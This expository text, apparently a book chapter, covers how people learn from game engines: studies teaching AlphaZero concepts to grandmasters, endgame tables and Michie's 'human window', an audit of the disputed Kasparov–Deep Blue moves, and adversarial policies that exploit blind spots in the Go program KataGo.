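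Cui and colleagues also tested 30 university students on 30 puzzles from a children's book on tactics. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's solution and ten with a description by o3:

| Help | Opponent follows the main line | Up to three replies tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 43.7% |
| Book's solution | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| o3's description | 60.4% | 51.3% |
| Perfect play | 72.2% | 72.2% |

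Both kinds of description helped. The book's descriptions helped slightly more than o3's when the test included other replies, but the difference was tiny compared with the variation between students. As a player, o3 did better with its own descriptions than with the book's in both tests, so a language model is an imperfect substitute for a human reader.

The study shows that people can follow these descriptions, which often state the winning moves outright. As in the earlier experiment with coloured maps, players did not have to apply an idea to a new position on their own.

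In one puzzle, a small error spoils an otherwise good description. White captures a knight on d5 with the queen, Black recaptures, and a knight check on c7 forks the king and queen. According to the book, White regains the queen and has won a piece. o3's description gives the same moves but has the queen capturing a pawn. A student can play the combination from this text but will misunderstand what White gains.

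Press and Golubev adapted this method to their own test, where it scored 2.4 percent. The two results do not conflict, because an instruction like "Take on d5, then fork on c7" is excellent for one puzzle but useless in most other positions. Part of the low score may also come from converting a plan into a true-or-false function, a use it was never meant for.

### One move, two explanations

In a 1980 game between Anatoly Karpov and Evgeny Ermenkov, the move to explain is a knight move to e4. Press and Golubev gave the same example positions to BinProp and to the concept-based method of Kim and colleagues. The concept-based method pointed to the centralized knight. BinProp pointed to a combination of material balance, king safety and attacking pressure, and its explanation scored much higher. These invented counts show how two such motifs might do on the 24 test boards:

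| Motif | Correct on positives | Correct on negatives | Correct on nearby negatives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player has a knight on e4 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0% |
| Material is level, and the player has the safer king and the stronger attack | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |

Suppose a few moves after the knight arrives, the player wastes a turn on a pawn move and the opponent trades off the player's most dangerous attacking piece. The advantage is gone, but the first explanation still applies because the knight is still on e4. The second explanation no longer applies because the attack is not stronger anymore.

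The second explanation is also better advice. A player who knows that the advantage depends on the attack has a reason to avoid that trade, but one who remembers only that the knight belongs on e4 doesn't. However, the second explanation doesn't show why the knight should go to e4 in particular, since other moves might also strengthen the attack. For that, the player still needs a concrete line, such as one in which the knight joins the queen in attacking a weak square.

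A player can try a rough version of this test on any comment by following the engine's line for a few moves, substituting a move that loses the advantage, and checking whether the comment still seems to apply.

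## Testing whether people can learn what the machine knows

None of the experiments with saliency maps or written plans tested whether players could apply what they had seen to new positions without help. Endgame tables are a good place to start looking for such tests because they contain a perfect answer for every position they cover, but no explanations.

### Perfect play without reasons

A program builds an endgame table by working backward. *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames* (Niblett, 1982) describes the result as a series of sets. The first set contains the positions where White has already reached the goal, such as checkmate. A position with White to move joins the series if at least one move leads to a position already in it. A position with Black to move joins only if every legal move leads to such a position. Each set's number is the number of plies White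 needs to reach the goal against the best defence. White plays perfectly by moving to the lowest-numbered set available, and Black by moving to the highest.

*From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, mentions two early endgame tables. A 1977 table for king and pawn against king had 98,304 entries, one for each combination of 24 pawn squares (the other 24 are mirror images) and 64 squares for each king. Ken Thompson's table for queen against rook had about 4 million entries.

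At a conference in Toronto in the late 1970s, two international masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried to win with the queen against Thompson's table. The side with the queen can win from nearly every starting position, and masters normally do so against human opponents, but Berliner and Day failed repeatedly. Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, reported that they then wanted to ask the program for the key ideas behind its defence, but the program contained none.

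Niblett offers a partial explanation. The table's defence moved the rook away from its king, which is risky according to chess theory because a lone rook is easily lost to a fork or a pin. Human defenders avoid this, so the masters probably had little practice against it.

### The human window

Michie argued that a method of play must meet two conditions before a person can both use and understand it. It must be executable, meaning that a person can carry it out, and intelligible, meaning that a person can see how it serves the goal. He called the range of methods that meet both conditions the human window. Van Emden and Vellino compare four ways to play queen against rook:

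| Method | Memory | Calculation | Executable by a person | Intelligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the position in a table | About 4 million entries | One lookup | Yes | No |
| Search to the end of the game | Very little | The whole game tree | No | Yes |
| Rules that match types of position with moves | Moderate | Moderate | Yes | Yes |
| Rules that match types of position with goals, plus a short search for each goal | Moderate | Moderate | Yes | Yes |

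Goals save a lot of calculation because they make each search much shallower. Suppose a win takes 30 plies and each position has 10 moves. A full search covers 10³⁰ lines, but if an expert splits the win into five stages of six plies, the five searches cover 5 million lines in total.

Ivan Bratko's rules for king and rook against king are an example of such a method. White gives mate if possible. Otherwise White tries, in order of preference, to shrink the area in which the rook confines the black king, to bring the white king closer, or to keep the area as it is. If none of these is possible, White uses the rook to separate the two kings. Niblett had a computer check the rules from every position and found that they always win, in at most 69 plies. Playing from the table wins faster, but a beginner can memorize the rules.

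As Shannon had noted, neither extreme, storing every position or searching to the end of the game, is possible for the whole of chess. Van Emden and Vellino assume 10⁵⁰ positions at 10 bytes each, or 10⁵¹ bytes, which is 10⁴² gigabytes and not the 10³⁹ they give. A program that searches to the end of the game needs only about 10,000 bytes of code. They use sketched graphs of time against memory, without measured times, to argue that the most efficient program lies between the extremes, close to the methods a person can follow.

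That argument works better for endgames than for modern engines. A program can lie between the two extremes and still be outside the human window. Stockfish, for example, combines stored knowledge with search, but people can't follow either its network's weights or its full search.

Michie's concern was practical as well as theoretical. He cited a Dutch steel mill where operators supervised a computer that controlled the rollers. They could not understand what it was doing, so they were tempted to intervene when it was working correctly. After they learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when they needed to.

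### Rook against knight

King and rook against king and knight is usually a draw, but the side with the rook can win some positions. The longest of these wins were unknown to chess theory before the table existed. In small trials at Edinburgh, Niblett and his colleagues never saw a master win one of them against the table. The endgame specialist A. J. Roycroft later passed similar tests after studying some of the very long wins.

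Roycroft's success shows that a person can use a table to learn something that theory had missed. But this is one specialist's result, and he may have relied partly on his memory of the lines he had studied.

The table also shows how much people had worked out by themselves. One position in this ending comes from al-Adli, who wrote in the ninth century about an ancestor of chess. Players rediscovered it in 1859 but analysed it wrongly, and nobody found White's best line until 1928. According to the table, White wins in 14 moves.

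Niblett compared the table with a 1941 textbook by the grandmaster Reuben Fine. In the al-Adli position, Fine gives an exclamation mark to a rook move that lengthens the remaining win from 11 moves to 17. The move still wins, and it follows a clear plan to separate the knight from its king, while the table's faster move requires more calculation. An experimenter who counted only the table's move as correct would mark Fine's move wrong, even though a student could learn more from it.

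### Turning tables into rules

The next step is to compress a table into rules that fit the human window. For the knight's side, Bratko wrote four rules based on textbook advice, such as keeping the king and knight together. While writing them, he found that it also helps to avoid leaving the king and knight a knight's move apart, a rule that no textbook contained.

The table then showed that the textbook advice fails in some positions. In one, Black's only drawing move takes the knight further from the king, while the natural move toward the king loses. Danny Kopec, a strong player working with the group, collected 20 positions that Bratko's program got wrong. Bratko revised the rules to favour moves that leave the knight a safe route back, and the program solved all 20.

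Niblett searched less than a tenth of the positions in the table for new failures and found over a dozen with the king and knight apart, plus two with them together. The program still played about as well as a master. But correcting every exception would have required either a major revision or so many special rules that people could no longer follow them.

Even king and pawn against king, one of the simplest endings, has this problem. Haworth and Velliste (1998), in *Chess Endgames and Neural Networks*, note that in about three quarters of White's wins with Black to move, the pawn just runs to the last rank. The other wins can be subtle. With White's king on d1 and pawn on c3, and Black's king on f8, White wins by moving the king to c2 but only draws by moving it to d2. Programmers kept adding rules for this ending, but the rules still didn't handle some positions.

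In rule induction, a program writes the rules. It receives a list of features and example positions labelled as won or not won, and builds a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a verdict. It then tests the tree on more positions, adds some of those the tree got wrong to the examples, and rebuilds the tree. Shapiro (1983) reports in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* that earlier programs of this kind had produced rules that people could not understand.

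He addressed this by having a chess expert divide the problem first. For king and pawn against king and rook, with White to move and the pawn one step from promotion, he used nine small trees on four levels. Each tree covers a question that a player might ask, such as whether the rook can give a dangerous check. The combined rules classified every position correctly, in an ending that players of international master strength found difficult.

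These rules are easier to read than one large tree, but a player can use them only to judge whether White is winning. A player could choose a move by applying them to the position after each possible move, but a move can keep a won position without making progress, so the player could repeat positions without ever winning. The expert who divided the problem also already knew what each question meant. To show that other players can use the rules, an experimenter would have to teach them to a new group and test the group on positions it had not seen.

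### Finding AlphaZero's own concepts

Experts supplied the features in these endings, just as researchers have to choose the concepts for a probe. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero without naming them first, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. The study appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

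The method starts from positions in AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, prefer different moves. These positions are likely to involve things that AlphaZero learned late in training. For each position, the team runs the full search and pairs the line AlphaZero prefers with one that the search rated lower. It leaves out pairs whose lines have similar values and visit counts, because the choice between the two lines may be arbitrary.

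The network produces a set of activations for each position in the two lines. Call these z⁺(t) for the preferred line at ply t, and z⁻(t) for the inferior one. A concept is a vector v, a list of weights on the activations, that scores the preferred line at least as high at every ply. The team looks for the v that minimizes

Σ |vᵢ|, subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t up to T

where T is the length of the lines. As with the AlphaZero probes, this keeps most of the weights at zero. As printed, a vector of all zeros would satisfy the conditions, so the actual computation must include something to rule it out. The team adds further conditions from inferior lines that branch off later. For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, such as losing a piece, it reverses the inequality.

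Many of these vectors represent familiar ideas or fit only one position, so the team applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. For each concept, the team collected more positions in which the vector favoured AlphaZero's line. As the student, it chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. It then trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on others. Choosing the student this way removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

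As a control, the team also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Training on concept positions led to more improvement, both on the concept test and on random positions. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the concept positions being better study material in general.

The second filter tested whether each concept was novel. The team recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmaster games. In layer 19, AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent directions and the human positions in 7,857. The team kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This removed another 27.1 percent, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original concepts passed both filters.

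"Novel" has a narrow meaning here, because both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network and the comparison depends on which games the team sampled. A concept that grandmasters know but seldom get to use could still pass this filter.

### Four grandmasters

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The team does not say which result belongs to whom. Each player worked through three phases of puzzles covering three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved one set without help. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main lines, but without names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they solved a new set. The team assigned puzzles to the first or last phase at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

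| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

There are no scores for the middle phase, when the players could see the solutions. The published table lists a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16.

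Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which is too small. Any set of whole-number changes with that average and that split between better, unchanged and worse has a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the published figure. The gain is probably more than chance, but the evidence for it is much weaker than reported.

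The more serious problem is that the study had no control group. No grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions and then took the same test, although the experiment with the student network included this control. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a player might simply start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that elite players are less likely to be affected because they routinely look for unusual ideas, which is plausible but could have been tested with a control group.

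The scoring may also have missed some learning. In the last phase, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another.

### What the grandmasters said

The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new", and described one as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". Their explanations of why a move works are more informative.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero plays it to g5 first and retreats to e3 only after Black attacks it with a pawn on h6. The bishop takes two moves to reach e3 instead of one, but the pawn on h6 weakens Black's king. In one line, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight and stands better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6. After studying the solution, the grandmaster wrote that the bishop move "is clever as it provokes h6" and that the pawn gives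 White a target for an attack.

This player solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before studying and two afterward. Both solutions improved the player's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, which fits Schut and colleagues' description of the concept. But that description is only their attempt to put the vector into words, and they acknowledge that the common idea in the puzzles may not be obvious.

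Another concept seems to involve playing for space instead of winning back material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-phase puzzle and later summarized the plan well, noting that White was in no hurry and Black had no active play. In the last phase, AlphaZero pushed a pawn to a4, a move the grandmaster considered but rejected because Black could try to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues treat this as a failure to learn the concept. The example also shows that a player can explain an idea well in one position and not apply it in another.

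### Imitation and understanding

Outside the laboratory, players can read Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan's book *Game Changer* (2019), which describes AlphaZero's habits, including early advances of the rook's pawns to a4 or h4. A 2022 paper by González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta examines whether human players have adopted AlphaZero's ideas. Schut and colleagues describe the work so far as preliminary.

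Even a sharp rise in rook's-pawn advances would not show that players understand them, because they might be following fashion or repeating an opening they memorized with an engine. A player who understands the advance should also know when not to play it. Similarly, if Go professionals now play more moves like AlphaGo's move 37, that alone would not show that they know when such a move works. Better results would be stronger evidence, but players can also improve their results by memorizing good moves.

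The grandmaster study goes further than counting moves because it used new positions. But the answer to every puzzle was AlphaZero's unusual move, so a player who had only learned to prefer unusual moves would also have improved. A better test would include similar-looking positions that require the ordinary move. The queen sacrifice offers a natural pair of positions, because it works with Black's pawn on h6 and loses without it.

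Endgame tables can supply many such pairs of positions, with answers that do not depend on an engine's evaluation. In one of the positions where Bratko's revised rules failed, Black has to move the knight to b6, and moving it to c7 loses. If White's rook stood on d5 instead, the move to c7 would draw. Bratko's rules did not distinguish the two positions because his measure of the knight's safety ignored the rook. A player who has only learned to keep the knight's route home open might make the same mistake.

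An experimenter could give one group of players an explanation of such positions and another group the same positions with only the correct moves. Both groups would then play new positions against the table, including some where the familiar-looking move is wrong. Any move that preserves the win or draw would count as correct, so players would not lose points for following a sound but slow plan like Fine's. If the first group did better, the explanation would have taught them something they could not get from the moves alone.

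## Checking a disputed move after the game

Anyone who explains an engine's move assumes that the engine chose it. In May 1997, Garry Kasparov doubted that Deep Blue had chosen two of its moves in the second game of their match, and suggested that a person had helped the machine.

To check such a charge, an auditor would establish the program's version and settings, secure its log, and check that the move was the program's own first choice. The auditor would then run the search again, compare the move with other engines' choices, and consult an endgame table if few enough pieces were left. In this case, most of these steps were done late or not at all.

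### Two moves in game 2

After 35 moves, material was level. Deep Blue, playing White, had both rooks on the a-file behind a pawn that could capture on b5. Black's bishop on d6 was not very active because Black's own pawn on e5 blocked it.

According to The Independent's chess column, everyone expected 36.Qb6, which attacks the bishop and threatens to win pawns. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Albert Silver, 2015) reproduces notes by the grandmaster John Nunn, who gives the continuation 36...Rd8 37.axb5 Rab8 38.Qxa6 e4. White has won two pawns, but Black's last move opens the bishop's diagonal and clears e5 for the queen. Nunn remarked that most programs of the time took the pawns without hesitation.

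Deep Blue instead played 36.axb5 axb5 37.Be4. The bishop blocked Black's e-pawn and left Black with no counterplay. Kasparov resigned eight moves later. Chess players on the Internet soon found what looked like a draw in the final position, starting with 45...Qe3, and Kasparov's team told him about it at lunch the next day.

*Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat, reports that after game 3 Kasparov claimed only the world's best players could find 37.Be4. He could not see how a machine that found it had missed an "easy" draw. His question was fair, because the same opponent seemed too strong for a computer on one move and too weak on another.

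Schaeffer and Plaat answer that search depth explains both why Deep Blue rejected Qb6 and why it missed the draw. Qb6 had the highest score at first, but its score fell when the search reached Black's compensation for the pawns. The draw was a few plies beyond the depth Deep Blue searched. The log for move 45, which Albert Silver reproduces in *Komodo 8* (2014), is consistent with this account. In Deep Blue's expected line, Kasparov trades queens and Deep Blue is ahead by 1.62 pawns. The line does not include 45...Qe3, and players still dispute whether that move draws.

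### Securing the program and its log

The rules let IBM's team change the program between games, so an auditor would need the exact version and settings from game 2. A sealed copy would establish which program to test, but not that the operator at the board had played the program's moves.

Kasparov asked for printouts of Deep Blue's calculations, and IBM refused. Late in the match, IBM agreed to place a copy of the logs with a neutral party, according to the news report *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*. Weeks after the match, Kasparov complained that he still did not have the complete printouts. IBM published the full logs on its website in 2000.

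A log that one side has kept for three years is weaker evidence than one given to a neutral person during the game, because the owner has had time to edit it. IBM could have handed each page to an arbiter in a sealed envelope without revealing anything to Kasparov before the match ended. The forum post *My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch* suggested designing better logs and showing them live to observers on site. Sealing a log protects it only from later changes, so the auditor also needs to know that it came directly from the machine.

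Kasparov had some reason to want such safeguards. IBM was both his opponent and the match's sponsor, and Schaeffer and Plaat note that it paid all the supposedly impartial people involved. They do not question the officials' integrity, and they point out that the same arrangement did not bother Kasparov in 1996, when he won.

IBM's side also has a case. Chung-Jen Tan, who led the Deep Blue team, said that the machine had no human help during the games. The psychologist and chess master Chabris (2002) writes in *A Match for All Seasons* that he was in the control room for the whole match and saw no intervention. A commenter on Silver's 2015 article, using the name of Joel Benjamin, the team's grandmaster, attributes the delay to indifference, says that IBM gave Benjamin copies of the logs in 1997, and asks why the team should have to "prove a negative".

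### Was the move the program's first choice?

The log of an earlier move in game 2, 26.f4, shows how to make this check. Nunn called the move stunning. The numbers in brackets are Deep Blue's scores in centipawns:

| Pass | Best move as the pass went on | Time at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | f4 (43) | 33 seconds |
| 10 | f4 (41), then Kh2 (42), then Bd1 (45) | 119 seconds |
| 11 | Bd1 (43), then f4 (46) | 234 seconds, when time ran out |

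The move played, 26.f4, matches the last entry in the log, so it passes the check. The log also shows that Deep Blue preferred 26.Bd1 on pass 10, so Albert Silver is wrong to write that it never considered another move. The engine Komodo 8 also chose 26.Bd1 when Silver ran it on the position.

Another comment attributed to Benjamin says that every move Deep Blue played was the first move in its principal variation just before it moved. If the logs are genuine, this rules out the simplest kind of cheating, in which an operator ignores the machine's choice and plays another move. One reader objected that IBM could have added the right line before printing the logs. The check also cannot detect a person who changes the program's settings during the game and then lets it choose the move.

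A log entry that matches the move played also does not explain why the program chose it. In *Deep Blue – Part II*, a 1998 newsgroup post, Keith Ian Price reports asking Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chess chips, about the disputed moves. According to Price, Hsu said that the machine had been examining 36.axb5 alongside 36.Qb6 all along, and that Qb6 led until the program rejected it at the last minute, but he did not know why. The logs were too basic to show the reason, since the team had no way to record what all the chess chips were doing, and the rules had kept Hsu from using the terminal to investigate during the game.

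This second-hand account does not quite agree with the others. Schaeffer and Plaat place the rejection of Qb6 one move later, and say that Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on 37.Be4. In a forum post, *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, Mader (2006) reads the published logs as showing almost seven minutes for move 36. The queen could go to b6 on either move, so the writers may have confused the two moves. The program's rules would at least produce a long think, because they allowed extra time when the best move's score dropped sharply.

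### Running the search again

Rerunning Deep Blue on the disputed position could not have reproduced its search exactly, because small differences in timing could change the search tree. Campbell and colleagues did not consider this non-determinism a major concern, although it made the system much harder to debug.

The log of move 26 shows how a small difference in timing could change a move. Deep Blue switched back to f4 during its last pass, by three centipawns. If time had run out just before the switch, it would have played Bd1. A rerun that ended in Bd1 would therefore not be evidence that a person had chosen f4.

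An auditor could run the search many times. If the machine chose 36.axb5 even occasionally, it could evidently find the move without help. If it never chose the move in ten independent runs, its chance of doing so could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 100 runs without the move, that upper limit would fall to about 3 percent. Even then, the auditor would have to be sure that the settings and the results stored from earlier turns matched those in the game.

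Nobody can now check the disputed move on Deep Blue itself, because IBM dismantled the machine after the match. The closest available check is Campbell and colleagues' test of Deep Blue Jr. on the position before move 37, but they do not report which move it chose.

To Kasparov's supporters, dismantling the machine looked like destroying evidence. According to the comment in Benjamin's name, IBM had simply finished with chess and wanted the expensive hardware for something else. The two sides also disagree about why there was no rematch. Kasparov publicly demanded one, but Hsu wrote in an open letter in January 2000 that Kasparov had in effect backed down, according to the newspaper column *In a Deep Blue funk over Kasparov* (2000).

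Exact replay is possible with a modern engine in the single-threaded setup described earlier. A successful replay shows that the program would have chosen the move unaided, which removes the reason for suspicion. It does not show what happened in the playing room.

### Asking other engines

Players have also given the two positions to other programs. The later results come from the forum thread *Deep Blue - Kasparov, 1997 game 2* and from Albert Silver's 2015 article.

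| Position | Engine | Test | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before move 36 | Fritz 9 | Mader, 2006, 21 hours | Qb6, with axb5 fourth |
| Before move 36 | Deep Shredder 9 | Mader, 2006, 47 hours | Qb6, with axb5 second |
| Before move 36 | Apparently Rybka 3 | Dann Corbit, about 2008 | axb5 |
| Before move 36 | Komodo 8, Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 | Albert Silver, 2015 | axb5 |
| Before move 37 | Rebel 8.0, from 1996 | Forum user, 2021, one hour | Be4 |
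| Before move 37 | Fritz 5.32 | Same forum user | Not Be4 |
| Before move 37 | Stockfish 14.1 | Forum user, 2021 or later | Be4 |

Mader found his results suspicious. He estimated that Deep Blue had examined about 55 billion positions before move 36. Fritz examined 75 billion and Shredder 66 billion, and Mader expected newer programs to make better use of the positions they examined. But searches of the same number of positions are not equivalent, because the programs extend different lines and evaluate positions differently.

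His own output also weakens the case for suspicion. Fritz's score for 36.Qb6 rose to 2.00 pawns early in the search and ended at 1.04, while Shredder's fell from 1.39 to 0.52. Neither program switched to another move, but both scored 36.Qb6 lower as they searched deeper, which is what the programmers say happened in Deep Blue.

Move 36 is in any case a poor test, because the alternatives are close. Komodo put White 0.84 pawns ahead after 36.axb5. If White started with 36.Qb6 Rd8 and then played 37.Be4 instead of taking pawns, Komodo gave White 0.97 even after Black's best reply. Albert Silver concludes that 36.axb5 was very strong but not the only good move, and that the order of White's moves was not essential. (His employer, ChessBase, sells Komodo.)

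The difference is much larger on the next move. Stockfish 14.1 puts White 2.28 pawns ahead after 37.Be4 and only 0.64 ahead after 37.Qb6. The result with Rebel is more relevant to the accusation, because it shows that a home program released before the match could find 37.Be4. But the user ran Rebel in an emulator on a modern computer and did not work out how long the search would have taken in 1996.

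Another engine's agreement with Deep Blue shows that a machine can find the move, but not that Deep Blue found it. Disagreement is equally inconclusive because Deep Blue's evaluation had unusual features. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu describes a bonus for keeping the option to open a file when the opponent does not have that option. He connects it with the way Deep Blue lined up its pieces on a closed file in game 2. The bonus may explain the build-up on the a-file, but not why the machine opened the file on move 36.

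Endgame tables cannot help with either move, because 24 pieces were on the board before move 36. The disputed final position still has 20, far too many for a table to show whether it was a draw. With few enough pieces on the board, an auditor could use a table to prove that a move kept or lost a win, but not to prove who chose it.

Overall, the evidence favours IBM. The accusation rested on how surprising the moves were, and later engines have made them seem much less surprising. Kasparov accepted this in his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, where he wrote that he was "wrong" and owed the Deep Blue team an apology. His separate complaint about the logs was reasonable even if nobody cheated.

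### The odd move in game 1

On its 44th move in game 1, Deep Blue moved a rook to d1. According to a widely repeated story, a bug prevented the program from selecting a move, so a fail-safe picked one instead. Kasparov won the game on the next move.

The best-known source for the story is *The Signal and the Noise*, a 2012 book by the statistician Nate Silver, who interviewed Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team. Campbell was in a position to know about a bug, though he was recalling it about 15 years later. The claim that Kasparov mistook the random move for deep calculation and lost his confidence is harder to trust, because a programmer could not observe what Kasparov was thinking.

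The bug also conflicts with the claim that every move Deep Blue played was the first move of its principal variation, unless the fail-safe wrote its own choice into the log. The log entry for move 44 is therefore the first place to look for confirmation. The bug probably did not affect the result. In the forum thread, a user who checked game 1 with Stockfish 14.1 lists three errors by Deep Blue, the last on move 36.

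### A game with a stored proof

In checkers, an auditor can verify a move without trusting the program that played it. *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), by Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues, reported that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. They computed tables for all of the roughly 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then connected the starting position to those tables.

The proof has two trees, one for each side, showing how that side can answer every move by the opponent and still draw. The team stored only the top of the proof, about 10 million positions, and used a solver to fill in the rest of a line on request.

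A sceptic with enough computing power can write a new program, rebuild the tables by working backward from finished games, and check that every line in the trees reaches a result at least as good as a draw. Dozens of computers shared the original work, and differences in timing could have led them to a different tree, but any complete tree proves the same result. The Deep Blue dispute, by contrast, was about what the program had done in one particular search.

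The checkers proof covers the starting position and the lines needed to establish the draw, not every position that can arise. It also couldn't settle a suspicion like Kasparov's that a program had received human help. The proof might show that the program's move preserved the draw, but a human expert could have suggested the same move.

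## Searching for blind spots in a strong program

The dispute over Deep Blue began with moves that surprised a strong player. A program can also misjudge a whole kind of position without anyone suspecting it, because such positions rarely occur in its games.

Suppose a certain pattern appears in one game out of 10,000, and the program loses every game in which it appears. Against equal opponents, this fault lowers the program's rating by less than a tenth of an Elo point. A person who reads 1,000 of the games has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing the pattern. Self-play may not expose the fault either, because both sides use the same network. If that network scores a doomed group of stones as safe, neither side is likely to attack the group, so self-play may not produce the losses that would correct the score.

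The top programs for Awari, a game in which players move seeds between pits, regularly made mistakes, even though people assumed they were almost perfect. According to *Analysing KataGo* (2024), Romein and Bal compared the programs, Marvin and Softwari, with a database of perfect play and found that they chose a correct move only 82 and 87 percent of the time. No such database exists for full-size Go, so researchers have to look for faults in other ways, such as training an opponent whose only purpose is to beat the program.

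### An opponent trained against one program

KataGo is a leading open-source Go program. Like AlphaZero, it learns by self-play and chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first posted in 2022, trained an adversary against it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The training worked like this:

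1. The adversary starts with random weights and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. When the adversary searches, it uses its own network for its own moves and KataGo's policy output for the replies. It therefore looks for moves that work against KataGo, even if they would fail against a good reply.
3. The adversary learns only from its own moves, so it does not learn to imitate KataGo.
4. Once it wins often enough, the team replaces the opponent with a later version of KataGo, and eventually with one that searches more.

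The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, but only through a technicality. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while a few of the adversary's hopeless stones still counted under the computer rules. After the team barred KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the corrected program, and the new adversary found a more serious fault. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary leaves a small group of its own for KataGo to surround with a ring of stones, while surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning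 at over 99 percent, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

More search reduced the adversary's success but did not stop it:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. The last two rates come from so few games that the difference between them could be chance, but chance can't explain the fall from 97.3 percent. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists five games with positions where KataGo still missed the correct move after a billion visits.

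Averaging over many positions cancels errors only if some are too high and others too low. Here the network makes the same mistake in position after position, so the average stays wrong until the search gets close to the capture.

The adversary loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. KataGo therefore loses to it because of a blind spot, not because KataGo is the weaker player overall, and a single rating for each player cannot describe these results.

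### Other programs and human players

Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. These rates are low, but the adversary was still choosing its moves as if it were playing KataGo.

People adapted the attack better than the adversary did. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

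Many people had used KataGo as an opponent and an analysis tool since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the fault. Once the adversary had shown the pattern, a person could understand and use it. Although what people learned was a weakness, this is one of the clearest cases of people learning something from a game program.

### Attempts to repair the fault

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the attack.

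In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, a copy of KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the other, the team trained a Go program with a vision transformer to test whether the design of KataGo's network made it vulnerable. KataGo's convolutional network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

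They trained a new adversary against each program, and all of these adversaries used cyclic groups:

| Program under attack | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
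| Vision transformer | not reported | 78% | 467% |

After nine rounds, the program usually beat every earlier adversary, provided it searched at least a little. But the defence made it somewhat weaker in normal play, and KataGo without the defence won 66 percent of their games at equal search. Another adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, beat the defended program 81 percent of the time at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096, so the defence at least made new attacks harder.

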